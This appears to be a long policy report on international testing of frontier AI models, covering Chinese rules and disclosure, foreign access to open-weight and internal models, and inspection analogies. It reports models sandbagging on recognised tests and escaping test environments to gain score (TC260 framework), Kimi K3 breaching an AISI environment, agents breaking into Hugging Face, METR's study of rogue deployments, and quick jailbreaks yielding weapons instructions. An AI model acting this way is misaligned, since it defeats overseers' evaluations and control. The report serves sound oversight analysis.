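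The assessment deals mostly with what a chatbot tells its users. Compliance Week argues that the CAC could extend it to dangerous capabilities without any new legal theory. The CAC would need standards that define what triggers a review and what evidence a developer must file on, for example, advanced hacking abilities. Inspectors already collect information on training data, algorithms and safety controls.

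They would also need to track versions better. The registry of filed models does not record updates, so it can't show which version officials examined. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi have one entry each, even though DeepSeek released R1, V3.1 and V3.2 in 2025 and the other two also went through several versions.

### Guidelines for agents, and a binding standard to come

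On May 8, 2026, the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint document on AI agents. News reports have called it both "rules" and "guidelines". The state news agency, Xinhua, uses "guidelines" in *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*.

In the document, the three agencies list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They also say users should know what an agent decides on its own and keep the final say. The agencies aim for 70 percent adoption of agents across major industries by 2027, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors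 will regulate themselves.

Most of that depends on standards that don't exist yet. In July the national standards administration approved drafting one, called "Basic Requirements for the Security of Agent Applications" in English. According to 宜 (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, it will cover agent products and services for the public, with requirements specific enough to test, and is meant to give regulators a legal basis for supervision, market access and technical testing. The lead drafters are the telecoms company China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre, under the CAC's supervision. China Mobile therefore has a large part in writing rules for an industry it works in.

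### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the Chinese document closest to the concerns of AISI and CAISI, and it is advisory. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published it on September 14 under the CAC's guidance. The framework warns that models may acquire system privileges without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their real abilities. It cites cases, without naming any company, in which a model recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or broke out of its test environment and entered real outside systems to improve its score.

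The paper also acknowledges weaknesses on both sides of the open-weight debate. Only the developer designs a closed model's safeguards, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards, and the developer has no way to repair every copy.

China's official view of AI's dangers has changed quickly. The first version, in 2024, said only that AI might one day obtain resources and replicate itself. The second, a year later, added that its intelligence might leap suddenly. By the time of the third, some of the listed dangers had already happened.

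TC260 advises developers to validate safety during training, but the advice is not legally binding. However, Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the second version of this guidance could preview technical standards and possibly regulations, and the agent standard now in preparation covers some of the same risks.

| Text | Date | What developers have to do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | August 2023 | Security assessment and filing for many public services | Yes |
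| Rules on AI services that imitate people | April 2026 | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Yes |
| Agent guidelines | May 2026 | Detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour | Mostly through later standards |
| Mandatory agent standard | In drafting since July 2026 | Meet testable security requirements for public agents | Once in force |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Follow advice on a wide range of risks | No |

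A general AI law could change the last row. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

Since 2025, China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not to the public, as Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American system, Beijing might therefore know about it early and could decide whether to use the new incident channel with Washington.

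### The association that represents China abroad

In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they describe as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It is far less involved in testing than the London institute it was modelled on. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that its main function was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently.

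The association is a coalition of existing institutions, so the government did not have to pick one over the others. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. They have credibly claimed government support, although the exact relationship is unclear.

| | CnAISDA | AISI | CAISI |
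|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Represent China abroad and advise its government | Test frontier models and study their risks | Test frontier models, with a focus on national security |
| Form | Coalition of existing institutions | Government institute | Commerce Department body |
| Staff and money | Experts who work at other institutions | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | $10 million a year |
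| Unreleased models | No apparent testing role as of June 2025 | Voluntary access, with interruptions in 2026 | Agreements with five American companies |

The testing expertise is elsewhere, mainly at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, reported that the February 2026 revision focused much more on frontier risks.

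Some of CAICT's findings have been unfavorable to the domestic industry. An earlier issue of *AI Safety in China* reported CAICT's finding that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. In the second quarter of 2026, CAICT tested agents and found that their content was generally under control but that they behaved harmfully at high rates in other respects, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*. That result is a good argument for the binding agent standard, because a regulator who checked only what the agents wrote would have missed the problem.

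In July 2026 another institute under the same ministry began recruiting companies to build a second benchmark, saying existing frameworks were inadequate. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Hacking and biological weapons are not among the six, though they may be among the 31 specific risks the institute plans to cover.

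### Published safety results for 31 of 857 releases

Chinese developers publish very few safety test results. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine leading companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the 31 had a result available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and the remaining 13 presumably had statements that did not meet its definition of a safety result.

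A result counted as a disclosure only if it was specific and tied to a named model. It could concern harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general claim that the company had trained or evaluated the model for safety did not count.

This definition is reasonable, but SemiAnalysis's counting method lowers the percentage. SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). A company that published tests of its largest model and released it with five smaller versions would get credit for one release in six. The total also includes 116 research models, and some of the older releases were probably too weak to be dangerous. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, because companies name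 and count their versions differently.

There is no American figure comparable to the 3.6 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some major launches, but the report includes no equivalent count covering all their smaller models. The figure therefore shows that disclosure is rare in China, but not how much rarer it is than in the United States.

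SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding is more useful for judging frontier risk because it doesn't depend on how one counts small models. The American and British institutes were testing for hacking and biology in 2024.

Companies may test in private. DeepSeek says in a general document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks. But Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the system card for version 3.2, released in December 2025, did not mention any safety tests before release. An anonymous source has claimed that the company does test new models for dangerous capabilities but doesn't disclose it, according to *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk*, a LessWrong post. Chinese regulators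 might be able to check that claim, but outsiders can't. A foreign government that wants to know about DeepSeek's next model has to wait for its release and test it itself.

### Testing Chinese models without Beijing's consent

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, a foreign institute can run the model on its own computers. It can remove the safeguards, train the model further and repeat the tests as often as it likes without the developer knowing. AISI and CAISI have to negotiate with American companies for this kind of access.

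The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 fell short of this because Moonshot had not yet published the parameters. In August, Kimi K3 got past the barriers of an AISI test environment. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) carried the headline "Kimi curbs cyber offense". The company may since have tightened its safeguards against hacking, although nothing links this to the foreign tests. If a company has no agreement with an institute, neither the company nor its government is obliged to reply to the institute's findings.

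Small organisations can examine these models too. In Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, researchers at the China Media Project reported that they needed only a simple jailbreak and about five minutes to get DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to give instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and several explosives. They contrasted this with AISI tests in which some unnamed models took up to seven hours to break. The comparison is rough because the testers were different and the requests probably were too. But DeepSeek's own figures also suggest weaker safeguards, with a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI.

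Because of this openness, a bad test result comes too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading. If CAISI found a dangerous ability in an unreleased American model, the developer could delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards. If it found one in a Chinese model with published parameters, copies would already be on computers around the world, and anyone could remove the safeguards. Foreign institutes could still warn hospitals and software companies about what to defend against.

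China gets no credit at level 4 of the five levels of participation, which covers tests before release. But its companies reveal more than their American rivals in one respect, because open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 can be downloaded and run privately, while nobody outside the United States can do this with Claude Mythos. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models had proved less useful.

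The American and British institutes can examine Kimi in detail, but Beijing has no comparable access to American models. Anthropic refused to give it access to a new model that the company considered too risky to release, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure. His agencies have to prepare for such models without being able to examine them.

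This imbalance may not last. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* cautions that the Chinese state may not continue to support open weights. Developers have also begun to leave a gap between launching a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service in the autumn of 2026 and promised the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026), and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. China introduced new AI export controls in October. Concordia AI judged that these did not mean the end of open weights, but a government that controls exports could one day decide which weights its companies may publish.

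### The United Nations and a new organisation in Shanghai

China says the United Nations should have the main role in governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this on September 15, 2026, and called for "true multilateralism", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He added that no country or company could develop effective solutions alone.

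Xi Jinping had set out the other half of the position in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*). He didn't name the United States, but the complaint fits American chip controls. TC260 makes it more directly in Framework 3.0, which lists the export controls of "individual countries" as a supply-chain risk to AI. Beijing would probably see first review as another example, even though Britain has lost the most from it so far.

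China also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. None of these five belongs to the Network. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony and said the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

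WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation with a founding agreement and a headquarters, whereas the Network is a forum of institutes. WAICO's declared aims are broad (AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair"), and those listed by Xinhua do not include testing models. Xi presented the organisation as a response to the call of developing countries, and also promised them 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. When he promoted the idea at the 2025 APEC summit, he said the organisation could set governance rules, according to Dawn. The newspaper also noted that the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies.

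A country without a frontier developer may find WAICO more attractive than the Network, because WAICO offers training and a vote. The Network offers a method for testing models, which a poor country may not have the computers to use.

### Should China join the Network?

Chinese state media object to China being left out of Western plans for AI safety. After American AI executives called in September for slower development, a China Daily editorial said that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", as quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The Global Times argued that exclusion would raise the risk of losing control of AI. Both papers were attacking the executives' proposals, not the Network, and neither editorial was a request to join it. But their reasoning applies equally well to a testing network without China,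 which makes most of the leading open-weight models.

The best technical case comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a joint Chinese and British report for the China-based World Internet Conference. It calls for countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that the results are comparable and others can review them. It also calls for tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax. The report does not represent any government's position, but the first of these proposals describes much of what the Network already does. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

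The Network could invite CnAISDA to represent China. Singer and colleagues see the association as a sign that China is willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN, its traditionally preferred venue. CnAISDA has no testing role, but this need not be an obstacle, because Kenya joined the Network without one. Still, a Chinese delegation without CAICT's testers would have little to contribute to a joint exercise.

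China has its own reasons to stay out of the Network. It would be the eleventh member of a group whose first guidance grew out of an American draft, and whose American member has said it takes part to "counter authoritarian influence". Joining would also be somewhat at odds with China's claim that the UN should lead, particularly now that China has its own organisation that needs members.

The most common Western objection is about trust. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, told Fox News in September that nobody could verify whether China honoured a commitment on AI: "We don't have trust and we can't verify" (quoted in Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He was talking about a slowdown, where the objection is serious. It is much weaker against joint tests of a released open-weight model, because any member that doubted a Chinese score could rerun the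 test.

According to Colville, Z.ai used to keep a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but has taken it down and says that future findings will go through state vulnerability databases. A Chinese institute that discovered a serious flaw during a joint hacking test might likewise have to tell its own government before its partners. The problem isn't unique to China, since American companies also went to Washington first with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December, but it is a good reason to leave hacking tests out of any first exercise with Chinese testers.

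Replying to a *Nature* article that praised Chinese regulation and urged other governments to join WAICO, Lingua Sinica objected that China's record doesn't support its claim to leadership. If the most closely regulated models are among the easiest to jailbreak, the regulation is evidently aimed at something other than preventing jailbreaks. That is an argument against following China's lead, but also for including Chinese developers in the same tests as everyone else, where weak safeguards would show up in the results.

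The LessWrong post suggests that China's appeals for cooperation would be more credible in Washington if China had binding domestic rules at least as strong as SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Beijing could begin with the mandatory agent standard. If the drafters include tests for agents that break out of their environment or deceive evaluators, risks TC260 already warns about, Chinese companies will have to produce the kind of evidence that AISI and CAISI look for. If the drafters concentrate on data leaks and excessive permissions, foreign governments will learn little more about the most capable models than they do now.

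## How private ownership of the models changes the arrangement

In arms control, a state usually makes promises about things it owns. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles because their own armed forces held them. No government owns Claude or GPT-6. A government that promises a partner access to such a model has to get that access from a company, by law or by persuasion.

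The US government can block foreign testing more easily than it can offer it. In June 2026 it used export law to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, but no American statute clearly lets it order Anthropic to accept British testers. Britain therefore needs Anthropic to consent and, at least, the US government not to object.

### Access that no government negotiated

A developer can let a foreign institute test a model before its own government has arranged access. AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 before the American institute had an access agreement with any company, although the two governments had already promised to share access.

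Companies could be just as casual about their own promises. At the Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government replied that the agreements it had just reached with companies in Seoul "speak for themselves". The government had no legal means of making the three companies keep their promise.

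### When the home government objects

A company's home government can also ask it to stop sharing models, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026 over AISI's access to new models. Such a request is hard to refuse because the US government is also a large customer and can take its business to a rival. Earlier that year, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on safety grounds, and the Pentagon stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, even though it says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns.

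If Washington objected to a company sending a model to London, the company would probably give way, because insisting would risk the same treatment and gain it only a set of test results.

An informal request also gives an ally little to challenge. When AISI did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1, ITPro could not confirm why Anthropic had withheld the model. Britain should have lobbied Anthropic if the company made the decision, or the White House if officials did.

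### Choosing who does the testing

Outside testers include nonprofits as well as government institutes. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. According to Help Net Security, METR, AISI and another outside group, Frontier Design, tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before release.

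In February and March 2026, four of these companies gave METR more access than the American and British institutes had in their joint tests of 2024. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also disclosed how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale but couldn't yet make one very hard to shut down.

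The companies kept considerable control over the process. Any of them could have left silently before approving the publication of its private information, and each could redact or anonymise what it had shared. They had no right to veto the final report, but METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with companies affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions.

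METR's later dealings with Anthropic are evidence against the expectation that companies will prefer lenient testers if they can choose them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data from mid-August and let it interview employees.

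A harsh review needn't end a tester's access. The company still decides when a test takes place and what it covers, which probably affects the result more than the tester's temperament does. A private tester also can't do everything a government institute can. CAISI can test in classified environments and draw on weapons specialists, which matters most for biological and nuclear risks.

### Models that never reach a release

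Testing a model before release assumes that the company will release it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which it had no plans to offer to outsiders. Staff used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

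Anthropic finished training two more models within months, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a summary of METR's November report. Employees with the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, the type of evidence METR had criticised in May, so they are better evidence of heavy use than of the exact productivity gain.

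Even models intended for outsiders are used inside the company first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Insiders may also have "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards. A model may be at its most dangerous during this period, and outsiders often don't know that it exists.

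The gap between internal and public models could grow. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Commercial motives could also widen the gap. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because their competitors could use them too.

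An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Axios linked the July break-in at Hugging Face to unreleased models, which supports the spokesperson's claim. A foreign government therefore has reason to worry about models that its citizens will never be able to use.

Most testing arrangements don't reach models that a company keeps for its own use. The American executive order of June 2026 counts its 30-day period back from the planned release to trusted partners, so the period never begins for a model that no partner will receive. China's main rules leave a similar gap because they apply to services for the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found the same weakness in a proposed US law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which had no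 means of enforcement against a system that stays inside the company.

State and European rules go further. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but neither law defines how much use counts as "extensive" or sets up independent checks. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model, including to develop other models. The EU is therefore entitled to information that the UK government can only request. That entitlement is weaker for models used only internally, because the detailed reports are due when a company puts a model on the European market.

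*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in these reports, but concedes that outsiders can hardly confirm a report without access to the models. It cites METR's pilot as one way to get that access. METR assessed each company at a set time, whether or not the company was about to release anything, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A government institute could ask for the same terms. Assessment at set times would also suit internal systems, because staff keep modifying them and there may be no finished version to submit.

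### What companies gain and what they risk

Outside tests make a company's claims more believable. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, some observers suspected marketing and others saw a major shift in AI capabilities. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes AISI's findings as a third-party check on both claims and says the truth probably lay somewhere in between. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version had completed one simulated network attack in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Anthropic also uses outside tests to support more reassuring claims. For Mythos 5, it cited METR's work as consistent with its own conclusion that the model was still well below its engineers at AI research.

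Investors are another audience for the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), they had to persuade Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. A government test helps persuade governments, and may help persuade investors if they fear a ban or a recall.

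Cooperation can also keep a market open. Anthropic promised American agencies earlier access, among other commitments, before the June export controls ended. In Europe, a company can sign the code of practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. Voluntary testing may also reduce the pressure for stricter rules. The Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. That policy would be harder to defend if companies refused to let anyone check their work.

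The most obvious risk is that secrets will leak. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report, including what was speeding up the company's progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. Britain may be a relatively easy partner because it has no frontier developer that could profit from a leak.

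Companies also risk delay, though they accept considerable delay when they control the schedule. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, and said in November that new safety requirements could slow later releases. Anthropic told Axios that it might hold models back even at a commercial cost. Delay would be harder to accept if several foreign institutes each wanted several weeks to test a model in turn, because the company couldn't decide when the testing ended.

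Legal liability is a smaller concern so far. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own published safety framework. This is little money for a leading AI company, but it gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Antitrust law could matter more if companies tested one another's models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that regulators might see some forms of safety cooperation as rivals agreeing to limit output or exchanging sensitive information. Anthropic has asked US regulators for guidance on what is allowed. Government institutes partly avoid this problem because each company can deal with them separately.

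### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Companies made their most important joint promise on May 21, 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen developers signed at first, and the number later rose to 20. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, as well as Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AI companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish a safety framework explaining how they would stay below those thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. The text gives a special role to each company's "home government" as an evaluator and recipient of information too sensitive to publish, but it does not promise access to foreign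 institutes. In that sense, the companies had accepted a version of first review by their home governments two years before Washington adopted it.

Many companies broke their promise to publish a framework, which is the easiest promise to check. Twelve had published one by May 2025. Six months later, eight of the 20 signatories still had not, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

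The existing frameworks are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. These standards are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, although thresholds were central to the Seoul text. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

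Stelling and colleagues measured what companies wrote, and what the companies do may be better or worse. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks at all, and recommends that outsiders check. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. Companies' promises have at least become harder to abandon, because California now requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them for violations.

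### How chemical companies came to accept inspectors

Governments have brought private industry under international inspection before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, covers thousands of commercial plants that make chemicals with both peaceful and military uses.

Chemical manufacturers helped design the system. They advised the negotiators during the 1980s, and in 1989 Australia hosted a conference of companies and governments in Canberra. Governments also ran trial inspections at working plants to learn what an inspector needed to see and what a company could safely keep covered. The trials had much the same purpose as the Network's joint exercises.

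The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which determine how intensively plants are inspected. If a plant makes enough of a Schedule 2 chemical to be inspected, such as a direct ingredient of a nerve agent, inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and may stay for up to 96 hours. For the more common chemicals on Schedule 3, they give 120 hours' notice and may stay for up to 24 hours. An annex on confidentiality governs what inspectors may record and who may read it.

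The treaty requires each member state to pass laws that make its companies comply. The United States did so, but officials need a warrant if a plant owner refuses entry, and the Senate insisted that samples taken in the country must not go to a foreign laboratory. Private ownership thus remained a problem under a binding treaty, though the treaty obliged the government to solve it.

American chemical companies lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention. They did not make chemical weapons and didn't want the public to think they did. They also stood to lose business if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that this could cost the industry as much as $600 million a year in exports. An AI company faces no comparable penalty if its government stays out of the Network.

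The comparison with chemical inspections is weakest on what inspectors look for. A chemical inspector can use an instrument to test a sample for listed substances. Governments have no agreed list of dangerous models, and a model's score depends on the prompts testers use and the tools and time they have. A company can also copy a model to another country within hours, which is impossible with a chemical plant. Chemical companies could renounce weapons without giving up a product, but a model's skill at finding bugs helps both programmers and attackers.

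Testers can query a model remotely without entering the developer's facilities or seeing the model's parameters, so the simplest form of inspection is less intrusive than a factory visit.

### Why the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add declarations of relevant facilities, visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations. The chairman of the negotiations, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text in spring 2001.

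On July 25 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said that it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" and would not make cheats easier to catch. The American drug industry had opposed routine visits, fearing that outsiders could learn about its microbes and production methods. The negotiations collapsed, and the members have not agreed on a replacement.

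Commercial secrecy was only part of the reason. The US government also wanted to protect its own research on defence against biological weapons, and the draft already let the host state limit what visitors saw. Unlike the chemical treaty, the protocol had no powerful US industry supporting it, so officials who disliked it for other reasons met little resistance from business.

For inspectors, AI is more like biology than chemistry. The same biological equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a tiny sample can grow into a dangerous quantity, so inspectors may find nothing conclusive. The American complaint that biological inspections would burden honest companies without exposing dishonest ones also applies well to testing models that can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

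A drug company's secrets may be in the organism or process that an inspector has come to see, whereas an AI company's are mainly in its parameters and training methods, which a tester who only sends text to a model doesn't see. The objection of 2001 is therefore weak against ordinary tests of a model. It is much stronger when testers ask how a company trains its models and uses them internally, and Anthropic's redactions in November concerned these subjects.

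The biological protocol needed the agreement of governments, and it ended when one powerful government refused. But AISI can continue working with any willing companies, as long as the US government doesn't object.

### Whether private control weakens sharing

There is a good case that private ownership of the models changes the arrangement. Companies can delay access, exclude a tester or keep a model for internal use, and a partner government cannot hold anyone to a treaty. Britain has spent more on its institute than any other member of the Network is known to have spent, yet a product launch in September 2026 could bypass it.

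One counterargument is that company ties kept shared testing going while the British and American governments drew apart. The published joint tests of unreleased models stopped after 2024, but AISI kept testing new American models through its own arrangements with the developers. British access might have lapsed much earlier if it had depended on an active partnership between the two governments.

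Government ownership would not necessarily have produced more sharing. The United States has exchanged nuclear weapons information with Britain under a treaty since 1958, so a state can share even its most dangerous technology with a close ally, but very few other countries have had a similar arrangement. Unlike a weapons laboratory, a company with customers in Japan, France and Britain has a commercial reason to reassure those governments.

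The events of 2026 suggest that companies can keep working with foreign testers when the US government is indifferent, but not when it is opposed. AISI's access continued through a year of cooler relations, then reportedly stopped at the White House's request and resumed after officials changed their minds. Private control makes sharing fragile, but judging by the record so far, the companies have been more willing than the US government to give foreign testers access.

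## Agreements made without the United States and China

Since September 2026, governments other than the United States and China have signed two statements on testing frontier models, and Britain wants a wider agreement in 2027. The statements are not binding on companies, but the European Union's AI Act is, and the EU has been able to fine the makers of frontier models under it since August 2026.

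### The call of September 21, 2026

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" during the UN General Assembly in New York. The 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Half of the Network's members signed, namely Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The United States and Britain, which are also members, did not. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that China, France, Japan and India also stayed out. Kazakhstan signed two months after it helped to found WAICO, the organisation that China proposed, so a state can evidently support both.

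The demand that attracted the most attention was for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". In the text published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders call on companies to include these tests in their own safety protocols. But a test is mandatory only if somebody can require it, and no signatory promised a law requiring these tests. On a literal reading, companies would impose the duty on themselves, much as they did at Seoul in 2024. The leaders also want qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks", but they did not say who decides which evaluators are qualified or whether sufficient access includes a version of the model without safeguards.

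Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". This access probably matters most to signatories such as Kenya and Moldova, which have no prospect of testing a frontier model alone. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said international cooperation must be backed by practical work and gave her country's institute as an example, CNA reported. The leaders did not ask for a slowdown in AI development, although several AI executives had done so days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

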